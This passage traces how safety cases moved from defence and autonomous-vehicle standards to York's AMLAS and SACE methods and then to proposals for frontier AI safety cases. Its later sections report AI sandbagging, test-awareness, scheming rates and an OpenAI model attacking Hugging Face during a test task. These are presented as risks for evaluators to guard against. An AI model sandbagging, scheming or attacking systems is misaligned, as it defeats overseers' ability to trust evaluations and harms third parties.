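The duty to report events goes further than UL 4600 because companies must disclose unfavourable evidence outside the company. Regulators can also use the benchmark of a competent human driver as a reason to reject a target that is plainly too low. They will still have to decide what such a driver would do in fog or beside a fire engine, and how a manufacturer can prove that its software performs as well. In September 2026 officials were still revising the guidance they will use to interpret the rules. The words "claims, arguments and evidence" are too common to show that the UN drafters borrowed from either UL 4600 or the defence standard.

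ISO has also issued a technical specification, ISO/TS 5083:2025, which gives guidance on designing and validating automated driving systems. Unlike the UN regulation, it has no legal force of its own.

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar benchmark by requiring ministers to publish safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2022 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended that applicants for authorisation submit a safety case. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for authorisation to regulations, which therefore determine what a safety case must contain. As of 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme operating in the second half of 2027.

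## How did the approach reach machine learning?

The safety case for a driverless car needs evidence about the neural network that detects pedestrians, and UL 4600 lets developers choose how to produce it. In February 2021, researchers at the University of York published a method for producing this evidence, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses the definition of a safety case from the 2017 issue of Defence Standard 00-56, which the drafters of UL 4600 had also used. Two of the six researchers, Richard Hawkins and Ibrahim Habli, had also helped write the 4+1 principles of software safety.

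### What breaks when a system learns from data

Engineers can usually trace a requirement for ordinary software to the code that implements it. If a winch controller must cut the power above 11 tonnes, a line in the program compares the load with 11, and a reviewer can read it.

Developers don't write an equivalent line for detecting a pedestrian. They collect a set of images and label each one, assuming that some unknown function gives the right label for every possible image. Training then adjusts the network's numerical settings until its own function gives nearly the right labels for the images in the set. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, described this as replacing detailed specifications with representative data. This is why the Ministry of Defence accepted, in its 2023 notes to 00-056, that tracing a requirement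 into a trained network may be impossible.

Tests also support weaker conclusions about a network than about ordinary software. One frame of high-definition video contains more than six million numbers, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. That is true of much ordinary software too, but a reviewer can read the winch's code and see that it treats every load above 11 tonnes alike. Reviewers have no comparable reason to expect a network to treat two similar pedestrians alike.

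Fixing a failed test may not fix the fault either. If the network misses a woman with an umbrella, developers can add that image to the training set and train the network until it detects her, but it may still miss the next person with an umbrella. A test result therefore supports a claim only about conditions like those tested, and someone has to argue that conditions on the street are similar.

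### AMLAS in six stages

AMLAS replaces the trace from requirement to code with a chain that runs from hazards through requirements and data to test results. Each stage ends with an argument pattern in Goal Structuring Notation, which developers fill in with details of their component. The method is mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples and finish training before use.

| Stage | What engineers start from | Evidence they produce | Claim it supports |
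|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | The component's requirements | Measurable requirements for the model; results of expert review or simulation | The model's requirements are a valid development of the component's |
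| 3. Data management | The model's requirements | Data requirements with a justification; three data sets; a log of decisions; validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Model learning | The model's requirements; development and internal test data | The model; a development log; internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Model verification | The model, its requirements and the verification data | Results of tests or mathematical proofs; a verification log | The model meets each safety requirement on inputs absent from its development |
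| 6. Model deployment | The model; system safety requirements; system and environment descriptions; operating scenarios | A log of erroneous behaviour; integration test results | The component still meets its requirements inside the system |

Hawkins and colleagues illustrated several stages with a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. In the scoping stage, engineers use the hazard analysis for the whole car to decide what its object detector must do. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to it and locate them correctly. Engineers write this requirement without referring to neural networks or metrics, because it should hold whatever technology the designers choose. They may set a less demanding requirement if a conventional sensor backs up the detector. They also have to consider that any human supervisor might catch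 the detector's mistakes or trust it too much.

The next stage turns "identify" and "correct position" into requirements a developer can measure. For performance, the model in the example must place the pedestrian within 5 pixels of the true position in each frame and identify any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. For robustness, it must perform as required across a defined range of lighting and identify people whatever their pose. Experts can then review these requirements, or engineers can simulate a car that meets them and check whether it drives safely.

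Both numbers need that check. If each pixel of the camera covers 5 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres, five pixels allow an error of 25 centimetres, but they allow 50 centimetres if the camera has half the resolution. The accuracy figure is a worse problem if it means the share of all frames that the model gets right. If only 5% of frames contain a person, a model that never reports anyone is 95% accurate and passes. Developers would need separate limits for missed people and false alarms, and Hawkins and colleagues themselves warned against relying on a single measure.

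In the data management stage, developers write requirements for the data under four headings:

- **Relevance:** the images must come from a camera mounted much as it will be on the car.
- **Completeness:** the images must cover the conditions the car will meet, such as sunlight, cloud and street lighting.
- **Accuracy:** the labels must be right, for instance by marking the edge of each pedestrian nearest the road.
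- **Balance:** no important group may be too scarce.

The training data for a kidney-failure model from the AI company DeepMind was poorly balanced, since 93.6% of the patients were male. Labels matter as much as balance. In one study of eye disease, a model made 30% fewer errors after researchers replaced labels from a majority vote of three specialists with labels the specialists had settled through adjudication.

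Completeness soon becomes impossible. For a detector of road signs, Hawkins and colleagues considered 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which gives

43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856

combinations. By the 3/T rule, testers would need 300 images without an error to show with 95% confidence that the error rate in one combination was below 1%. For all of them they would need about five million images. Under AMLAS, developers don't have to fill every gap, but they must look for the gaps systematically and explain why those that remain are acceptable.

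Developers use one data set to train candidate models and another to test them internally. One candidate is rarely best at everything. One may miss fewer pedestrians while another is less likely to brake unnecessarily, so developers record which they chose and why. Comparing the model with human experts can also help. In a test of a system that refers patients for eye treatment, the model classed urgent cases as routine 13 times, and one of the specialists did so 20 times. If a model's failures share a cause, such as bright sunlight, developers collect more images.

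Verification uses the third data set, which the developers must not see. Engineers can also try to prove mathematically that the model has a property. They have proved, for example, that a neural network version of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, does not give inconsistent alerts. Proofs about images are harder to use. Engineers can learn little about how a model handles rain from a proof that its output stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06. Paterson and colleagues added that the techniques do not yet scale to many industrial networks, so most of the evidence for a pedestrian detector has to come from tests.

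The last stage puts the model into the car. In a separate example, the model is right in only 80% of frames, so the car uses the majority result from a series of frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority is right with probability

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94.

But the errors may not be independent, as with the stop sign behind a branch. A model that misses a pedestrian in one frame because of a dark coat may miss the same pedestrian in all five. The safety case has to justify the assumption of independence as well as the 80%.

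### The search for failures, and how much is enough

The AMLAS guidance includes a search for counter-evidence, though it does not use that term. Hawkins and colleagues wanted the people who collect verification data to test models "to breaking point" and look for realistic ways the models might fail. The data should include difficult combinations that ordinary driving rarely produces, such as fog, rain, ice and an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road. These requirements are stricter than the 2023 defence clause on detecting counter-evidence, because the data must also stay hidden from anyone who could train the model to pass.

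Engineers record adverse findings about the model in the erroneous behaviour log. These include errors they predict from the test results and errors they detect in operation. They then have to show that the system can tolerate these errors. For example, if the model loses a pedestrian for only a few frames, the car can ignore the disappearance because people do not vanish. Unlike the open hazards on the Nimrod project, an unresolved entry in the log would leave a visible gap in the safety argument.

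In 2025 Paterson and colleagues replaced this log with a log of deployment assumptions, such as the hardware and inputs that the developers expect. They still called for monitoring against the safety requirements, but the deployment stage no longer has a dedicated record of the model's errors, which is a loss. The new log addresses a different problem. Developers may train a model with one software library and install it with a lighter one that stores the model's settings less precisely. The installed model then differs slightly from the one they verified, so they have to repeat the verification on the car's hardware. The CAA's objective of configuration consistency dealt with the same danger in 2002.

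The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* has no activity in which someone tries to refute the finished argument, a step the Ministry's 2007 guidance recommended. Its users try to break the model but only fill in the argument. AMLAS offers a prototype tool that assembles the safety case as engineers work through the activities. This saves drafting, but a team could fill in every box without asking whether the reasoning holds, much as air traffic providers could aim for 100 points under the CAA's scheme.

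The guidance gives less help with making evidence proportionate to risk, and it has no equivalent of the 2007 defence clause on this. It has no integrity levels, and it requires at least one verification activity for every safety requirement, however minor. Its clearest statement about risk is a note that the independence of verification should be proportionate to the criticality of the model. Separate data might be enough for a minor function, while a critical one might need a separate team or organisation. Otherwise, risk is reflected mainly in the requirements that engineers bring from the hazard analysis, since a more dangerous failure should lead to a stricter target.

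### Is York's defence work the link?

The stages of AMLAS fit the 4+1 principles closely:

| Principle | Counterpart in AMLAS |
|---|---|
| 1. Requirements address the software's contribution to hazards | Engineers write requirements to control the component's contribution to hazards (Stage 1) |
| 2. Intent survives as requirements become more detailed | Engineers check the model's requirements, and then the data requirements, against the original intent (Stages 2 and 3) |
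| 3. The software satisfies the requirements | Engineers test the model and then the integrated component (Stages 4 to 6) |
| 4. Engineers identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour | Engineers analyse the model's outputs and log its errors (Stages 2 and 6) |
| +1. Confidence matches the contribution to risk | Engineers give separate arguments for confidence in the data and training; independence rises with criticality |

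The match is weak evidence by itself, because the York researchers drew their principles from many standards and a careful safety method would usually fit them. AMLAS's 2021 reference list omits both the 4+1 paper and York's 2009 guidance on defence software. But it includes the 2011 paper by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues on confidence arguments, which deal with the assurance deficits described in that guidance. AMLAS also uses the paper's notation for attaching confidence arguments to a safety argument. Given these links and two shared authors, York's software work is very probably the main route from defence to AMLAS. The route starts from Issue 4 of 2007, which the 2009 guidance covers, and there is no sign that anyone went back to the 2004 text.

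The four headings for data, by contrast, come from a survey of machine learning assurance by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, which Paterson and colleagues named as the initial basis for AMLAS. Rob Ashmore worked at the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and he and a colleague there also reviewed the draft of AMLAS. So defence scientists contributed to the new material too, although Lloyd's Register Foundation and the university paid for the work.

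By 2025 the connection with the standard was looser. Paterson and colleagues took their definition of a safety case from Kelly's doctoral thesis and cited Issue 4 of 00-56 only as an example of safety cases in defence. They also cited Leveson's 2011 paper to support the claim that engineers had identified safety cases as the best approach for software, which is odd because she was one of the method's main critics.

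### SACE and the whole system

A car can be unsafe even if its pedestrian detector is perfect, so York's companion method, SACE, covers the complete autonomous system. Its users turn to AMLAS for the machine-learning components. York issued SACE in July 2022. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) published version 1.1 of *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* on 27 July 2026, with changes mainly to the final stage, on verification.

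SACE has eight stages. Engineers define the operating context, which covers where the system will work, what it will do by itself and which scenarios it will meet. They identify hazardous scenarios, including those that arise from the system's own decisions, and write a "safe operating concept" that specifies how the system must behave to avoid or control them. For the car at the crossing, the concept might include slowing down when a parked van hides the pavement. Engineers then turn the concept into safety requirements, justify the design and look for hazardous failures, repeating this work at each level of detail down to the subsystems. The seventh stage covers operation outside the defined context, and in the eighth, engineers verify the system.

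The York principles are easier to recognise here than in AMLAS. Hawkins and colleagues stated that the pattern for moving from one level of design to the next came from patterns "originally developed for the software aspects of systems". Requirements at each level must preserve the intent of those above, evidence must show that the system satisfies the requirements, and engineers must manage potential hazardous failures. These are the second, third and fourth York principles, applied to a whole vehicle.

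The seventh stage is the largest addition. In an AMLAS example, developers assume that a car will drive itself only in daylight. The car monitors the light level and returns control to a human driver when it drops too far. A car without a driver can't do this, so under SACE its engineers have to show that it can recognise the boundary of its operating context, that it crosses the boundary safely, and that it has a strategy for minimising risk once outside. Pulling over might be such a strategy, but the robotaxis that blocked fire engines in San Francisco show why engineers have to argue that the strategy itself is safe.

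SACE also deliberately leaves some things out. Its users must define "sufficiently safe" themselves, so like UL 4600 it has no pass mark. It covers individual systems, not groups of systems that work together, and only the work engineers do before deployment.

### Where engineers have used the methods

Festor and colleagues applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. According to Paterson and colleagues, the hardest part was deciding what the component had to do to be safe. Sepsis and its treatment are so uncertain that clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how a recommendation could lead to them. From this work they wrote specific requirements, including constraints on how the model learned.

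The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns from rewards instead of labelled examples, so it lies outside the main scope of AMLAS. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS's stages to such systems, using the example of a vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and spending as little time as possible in unsafe zones.

The fullest test of AMLAS by people outside York concerns SMIRK, an emergency braking system for avoiding collisions with pedestrians. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), by Borg and colleagues, combines AMLAS with the SOTIF process, which addresses harm that occurs without a fault, and notes that AMLAS produces 34 items of safety evidence. Paterson and colleagues called the work a critical and impartial evaluation. They reported that Borg's team, like the sepsis team, found context and safety requirements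 especially important, and benefited from repeating stages as results came in. Producing 34 items for a single component is a considerable burden for a small company, particularly as the guidance doesn't reduce the number for components that pose little risk.

York worked with the satellite company Craft Prospect on a system for detecting wildfires from orbit. The safety argument covered two hazards, missing a real fire and reporting a false one, and traced how they were controlled through all six stages. Craft Prospect's head of autonomous systems told the Centre for Assuring Autonomy that the mission was simulated, so the project shows that engineers can write the safety case but not how the detector would perform in orbit.

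Naval engineers, like the military aviation regulator, have taken an interest in AMLAS. UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026), the conference entry for a talk by Rajiv Murali of the defence company Thales, describes aligning the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS and making it stricter as people hand the systems more control. Tying strictness to autonomy would add the scale that the York guidance lacks, although autonomy is only one influence on risk.

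All these projects provide evidence about whether engineers can use AMLAS. None compared similar components developed with and without it, so they can't show that AMLAS prevents accidents or finds more faults than another method. Paterson and colleagues claimed only "some evidence of applicability", mostly for supervised learning, and were running further case studies. They listed three unsolved problems: defining precise safety metrics, justifying the data requirements on safety grounds, and monitoring whether the evidence remains valid in service.

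### Requirements fixed in advance

The AMLAS argument assumes (A1.1 in the pattern) that the hazard analysis for the whole system has given the component the right requirements. The CAA had made this one of the five things an air traffic provider had to demonstrate. Under AMLAS, that demonstration belongs in the safety case for the whole system, which is reasonable as long as somebody writes that safety case and keeps it consistent with the AMLAS argument.

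Suppose the car at the crossing reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², like the robotaxi in the earlier example. From 65 km/h it stops in just under 50 metres, so detection at 50 metres is barely enough. The company then allows the car onto roads where it travels at 80 km/h and needs 73 metres to stop. The detector still meets every requirement and each test result in its safety case is still correct, so only someone who compares the new roads with the old assumption will notice that the car can no longer stop in time.

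SACE reduces this danger because its users must define the operating context and argue that the definition is sufficient. It works best where they can do both. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024), which builds on SACE to assess trains at the concept stage, describes the method as suited to "complex but known" domains. A railway fits that description better than a city street does. Paterson and colleagues accepted that an open environment is particularly hard to describe completely, and that researchers are still working on how to show that a description is complete.

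An AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer shows how the assumption can fail in use. Its developers applied AMLAS, and the system went into clinical trials and clinical use. During deployment, the team found hazardous conditions that nobody had identified during design. In one, the system correctly classified a sample as cancerous but marked too little of the tissue on its map. A test that counted only correct classifications would have scored this as a success. The team had to return to the hazard analysis, which comes before the first stage of AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues want such reviews to continue throughout a system's life, but SACE leaves safety work after deployment to other guidance.

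## What do frontier AI safety case proposals inherit?

Engineers who use AMLAS or SACE start from a known job, such as detecting pedestrians at a crossing. But one frontier AI model may write software for a bank, answer a patient's questions and help a student with chemistry, and its developer can't list everything that people will ask it to do. Researchers have nevertheless been proposing safety cases for these models since 2024, and one of the most influential proposals takes its definition of a safety case from Defence Standard 00-56.

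### Definitions and their sources

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. It uses Goal Structuring Notation and cites Leveson and Haddon-Cave on what can go wrong with safety cases. Its evidence that the method works elsewhere is a 2016 review of British industries, co-written by Tim Kelly and Ibrahim Habli of York. It does not cite UL 4600, AMLAS or any defence standard.

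Seven months later, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, credited their definition to the 2007 issue of 00-56. They kept its demand for argument and evidence but reworded the conclusion to say that the system is "safe enough in a given operational context". They turned the definition's phrases into the four components of their scheme: argument, evidence, objectives and scope. They left out the requirement for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case, though they asked reviewers to check that the argument is valid. They cited UL 4600 as an example of guidance that could make safety cases cheaper to write and easier to review, but did not cite AMLAS.

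The third proposal, *Safety case template for frontier AI*, was published in November 2024. Four of its seven authors worked at the UK government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), which had made safety cases a research agenda that year. Goemans and colleagues used the Claims Arguments Evidence notation, named templates for autonomous vehicles by Robin Bloomfield and others as an influence on their structure, and thanked Bloomfield for his comments. Their link to British defence is therefore mainly through Adelard's engineers.

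*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, both cite Clymer's and Buhl's papers to define safety cases. The defence definition has therefore reached policymakers who may never have heard of 00-56.

Some AI researchers have also misread the defence standards. Feakins and colleagues quote a paper in which Bowen and others claim that, under the Ministry of Defence's 1997 standards, safety evaluations need only confirm a single compelling safety case, after which "testing can stop". But the 2007 text required contractors to keep checking the safety case against data from service.

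### The inability argument

Clymer and colleagues sorted the safety arguments a developer could make into four kinds. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that restrictions prevent it from doing so, that its behaviour is reliable enough to trust, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. They illustrated the first kind, the inability argument, with a robber who won't steal a diamond because he is an infant. An inability argument has to hold even if someone removes all the model's safeguards.

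The template by Goemans and colleagues applies this to cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and divides the claim until evidence can support each part:

1. Attacks are either conventional or novel. Developers can test for conventional attacks, but they have to monitor for novel ones after release.
2. For conventional attacks, developers write "risk models", each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a person without technical skills uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
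3. Developers choose proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that stand in for the attack. In "capture the flag" exercises, for example, the player has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system.
4. They set a threshold based on how well people with different levels of skill perform.
5. Evaluators show that the model scores below the threshold and that the test brought out its full ability.

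Developers can concentrate on the easiest attacks, because a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

Suppose evaluators have 100 exercises in finding software weaknesses. People without technical skills solve 8 of them using only internet searches, and cybersecurity apprentices solve 30, so the developer sets the threshold at 30. The model alone solves 18. This score seems to support the claim that the model can't raise a novice to an apprentice's level.

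But the evaluators gave the model only one try at each exercise. If it has an 18% chance of solving any exercise on any try, its chance of solving one within two tries is

1 − 0.82² ≈ 0.33.

It would then solve about 33 exercises and exceed the threshold. If it only ever solves the same 18 exercises, more tries would make no difference. The original score fits both possibilities, so the evaluators need repeated tries to tell them apart.

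Evaluators call the work of bringing out a model's full ability "elicitation". Goemans and colleagues wanted them to try different prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and train it further on successful examples until more effort brings little improvement. They also listed defeaters (reasons to doubt parts of the safety case):

| Claim | Main evidence | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| Novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk | Monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case and a plan for withdrawing the model | Harm may come too fast for anyone to respond; the developer has commercial reasons not to withdraw the model |
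| The developer chose the right risk models | Work by outside experts, or their review | Governments may keep some methods of attack secret |
| The tasks and threshold reflect real attacks | Experiments with people; expert estimates | Evaluators may prefer tasks at which the model does badly; separate scores may miss how skills combine |
| Evaluators elicited the model's full ability | Further training, records of each run and independent review | Other people may keep better techniques secret; hostile states may have better training data |
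| The model did not hide its ability | Further training; comparison with the trend for earlier models | The model may resist that training; the examples may suit it badly |

A lower threshold helps with some of these doubts, since it leaves a margin for attackers with better techniques than the evaluators. Clymer and colleagues also suggested testing easier versions of each task to show how far the model is from a dangerous ability. Neither measure helps much if the developer has overlooked a whole type of attack.

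The last row concerns "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly in a test. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. By April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* included sandbagging among the risks under study. In September 2026 OpenAI advised developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and to set limits beyond which work must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

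A model that recognises when it is being tested could undermine a safety case more seriously than one missing exercise, because it casts doubt on every behavioural test. More behavioural tests would not remove that doubt, so the developer needs the kind of diverse evidence that the 2007 defence text required. For an AI model, this might include studies of its internal workings or records of its training, but Buhl and colleagues warned that even developers did not understand those workings well.

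Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. Clymer and colleagues judged that tests of dangerous abilities can be strong evidence but scale poorly, because a model that could do half of all mental work would probably have some of those abilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level. A safety case for Astra therefore can't rest on the model being unable to carry out serious cyberattacks, and has to explain why neither people nor the model will use this ability to cause harm.

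### Capability thresholds

Many developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm and also needs sufficient safeguards during development.

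Feakins and colleagues compared capability thresholds to safety integrity levels. Both assign more demanding requirements to more dangerous systems, but an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) depends on how badly a failure in a particular driving situation could hurt people, while a capability threshold depends on what a model can do. Two models with the same ability may pose very different risks if one is free to anyone and the other is available only to twenty vetted researchers.

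The thresholds also govern safeguards more directly than evidence, whereas the 2007 defence clause on proportionality was about evidence. The cyber template is closer to that clause because it accepts limited elicitation for risks from unskilled attackers but calls for the best available techniques for skilled ones. It also expects a more thorough and forward-looking safety case for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw the model later.

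Some proposals use probabilities instead. Clymer and colleagues gave 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance that a system causes a catastrophe during its "deployment window", the period that the safety case covers. They wanted lower limits for worse outcomes, as in aviation. Even 0.1% could be too high for an industry that releases many models, because twenty releases, each with an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe, would carry a combined risk of about 2%.

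Buhl and colleagues' sample objective was far stricter, allowing a probability of less than one in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the 3/T rule for failure-free testing, supporting that figure from experience alone would take 30 million years without such an event. Any safety case claiming to meet it must therefore rely on a model of how catastrophes happen, and an error in that model could easily exceed the limit. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative objective because they thought a numerical one would look more rigorous than anyone could make it.

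Feakins and colleagues pointed out that if a model has even a tiny chance of causing human extinction, the severity seems infinite, and so does the risk. They proposed ALARP to address this problem. But no cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so ALARP helps only after someone has put a finite value on the loss or decided which probabilities are too small to count.

### Red teams and risk cases

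A red team is a group that tries to make a system fail or misbehave. In an inability argument, it works out how an attacker could use the model and designs the proxy tasks. Clymer and colleagues required the developer to argue that the red team is "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers, because the team will inevitably miss some methods. This is a stronger demand than the Ministry of Defence made in its 2007 guidance, where it asked people to try to refute a safety case but not for evidence that they were good at it.

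But red teams usually attack the model or its safeguards, not the reasoning in the safety case. A team could spend a month trying to extract instructions for a weapon without asking whether the developer had chosen the right threshold. To test the reasoning as well, Clymer and colleagues proposed that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. Regulators would consider it alongside the developer's safety case, as a court hears both sides in a trial. Buhl and colleagues also suggested risk cases as a way to reduce confirmation bias.

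Clymer and colleagues proposed that a rival author write a risk case alongside the developer's safety case, much like the "countercase" in Assurance 2.0. Feakins and colleagues objected, correctly, that Haddon-Cave had meant risk cases to replace safety cases and that British defence had rejected them. These are weak objections to this proposal, because Haddon-Cave's risk case was a renamed safety case, still written by the people responsible for the aircraft. A second document by outside experts would be expensive, and they would need access to the model, but it would give somebody a reason to look for what the developer missed.

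### How much confidence?

The claims in the cyber template are either true or false, while real evidence leaves some doubt about each. Its authors suggested assigning probabilities to the claims and carrying these through the argument. Suppose the conclusion depends on ten independent claims, and the developer is 95% confident in each. The probability that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If ten claims are each held with 95% confidence and their errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is wrong, which a reviewer who saw only the individual figures might not expect. But the errors aren't independent if evaluators used the same flawed method for several claims, and the 95% may itself be little more than a guess. The NASA study of confidence methods found that every method could give an implausible answer, which is a good reason not to approve or reject a model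 on such a figure alone. A developer could still use the calculation to decide which doubt to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues addressed confidence in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), one of the frameworks that Feakins and colleagues thought later work could build on.

### Keeping the safety case current

A frontier model can become more dangerous after release even if its developer doesn't change it. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past its safeguards, and programmers build tools that let it complete longer tasks. Buhl and colleagues therefore recommended updating the safety case at regular intervals and after events such as a new jailbreak. Their sample safety case allows for a year of expected improvement from better tools and prompts. When the model's abilities exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case.

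They also wanted developers to track measurements that support particular claims, citing Koopman's work on autonomous vehicles. For example, a safety case might claim that a model refuses 99.9% of requests for help with cyberattacks. If the model receives 10,000 such requests a day, it will answer about ten. If a new jailbreak lowers the refusal rate to 99%, it will answer about a hundred, and the developer should revise the safety case. The developer can measure this rate only if it can identify the harmful requests that the model answered, which is hard when an attacker has disguised them as ordinary programming.

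Clymer and colleagues wanted outside auditors to monitor the system continuously, and regulators to revoke its certificate immediately if new evidence invalidated the safety case. An aircraft operator can similarly ground a fleet. If people have already downloaded a model, revoking its certificate may stop companies from using it openly but won't remove the copies.

### What does not carry over

The defence definition refers to "a given application in a given environment". For frontier models, Buhl and colleagues interpreted this broadly enough to include release to the general public for any purpose. The developer can still specify who has access, through which service and with what safeguards. But knowing these limits on access helps much less in predicting what will happen than knowing that a winch will lift ten tonnes at sea. Buhl and colleagues accepted that developers might eventually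 have to write safety cases for narrower uses.

Developers also lack a settled list of hazards. Clymer and colleagues considered only catastrophes, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues asked whether, under this limit, a model that pursues the wrong goal in some situations is a hazard from the start or only once somebody can foresee enough deaths. The limit keeps the work manageable but excludes harms such as a chatbot worsening users' mental illness by agreeing with everything they say. A car engineer would record the dangerous behaviour first and rate its severity afterwards.

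AI developers also have little operating history to draw on, whereas an air traffic provider could use years of service experience with similar equipment. OpenAI was planning to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after it began to release GPT-6 Astra. Even a year without a catastrophe would show, by the 3/T rule, only that the rate was probably below three a year. Records of smaller incidents are more useful if the next model behaves enough like the previous one.

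### Testing at the end

Feakins and colleagues, all from York, made the most detailed criticism from within safety engineering. They argued that the AI proposals concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, whereas safety engineers build a safety case from the start of design until the system's retirement. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and tests are only one part of the argument for their safety. A developer who tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong can say much less about why it is safe.

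They also found a weak step in the cyber template, which cites evidence for its claim about novel attacks but gives no argument linking the two. The evidence consists of monitoring and emergency plans, which can't show that a model is incapable of a new type of attack. At best, they support a different claim, that the developer would notice an attack and stop it in time. Writing out the argument would have exposed this difference, and the template's own defeaters about speed and commercial pressure apply to the second claim.

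The criticism about timing applies to some proposals more than others. Goemans and colleagues called their work a template and said that a complete safety case for a model's whole life did not seem feasible yet. Buhl and colleagues recommended starting the safety case when planning a training run, using the draft to find gaps, and continuing after release. Clymer and colleagues counted both internal use and testing a model in a less secure environment than before as deployment.

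An incident in July 2026 strengthened the argument for starting early. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that an OpenAI model attacked the open-source platform Hugging Face while trying to complete a test task. A safety case that covered only public release would not have addressed that test.

To show an alternative, Feakins and colleagues sketched an argument about two hazardous events: a model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it deceives its developers about its goals. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, deployment and use. They cited a test in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive AI, found that a training method reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The developer might then accept the remaining scheming as a residual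 risk, though the sketch doesn't settle whether it should. If a model completed a million tasks in conditions like those of the test, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 cases of scheming, and the developer would have to explain in the safety case why none of them could cause a disaster.

A second dispute is about fixed rules. Clymer and colleagues wanted regulators to turn the lessons of safety cases into "hard standards" where possible. Feakins and colleagues replied that this removes the flexibility that justifies safety cases. Yet they thought industry standards resembling ASILs could help AI developers, despite engineers' old reservations about integrity levels. Buhl and colleagues suggested a reasonable compromise, in which developers write safety cases for the most advanced models and regulators write precise rules for older levels of capability once they know what works. This resembles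 Maibaum and colleagues' distinction between radical and normal engineering.

Other critics doubt that safety cases are worth writing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that they have bad "epistemic effects" (they make people reason worse) and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues replied that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That answers Greenblatt only if developers change their plans in response to the evidence. A company that has already announced a release date has the same incentive as the Nimrod contractors to treat the safety case as paperwork.

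Good reviewers could resist that pressure, but they are hard to find. Buhl and colleagues noted that a company's own safety team understands the model but lacks independence, while an outside ethics board may have too little time and technical knowledge. Regulators may need to pay unusually high salaries to recruit from the companies they oversee. Buhl and colleagues advised decision-makers not to rely heavily on safety cases until reviewers have enough capacity.

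### The position in late 2026

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 29 September 2026. It called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, but not internal or public use.

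The Indian Express lists their main recommendations. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating and penalise models that exploit flaws in a test. They should try to break out of their own "sandboxes", the sealed computer environments in which models train. A monitoring system should automatically pause a run when it detects dangerous behaviour, and developers should store records of the model's actions in a form nobody can alter.

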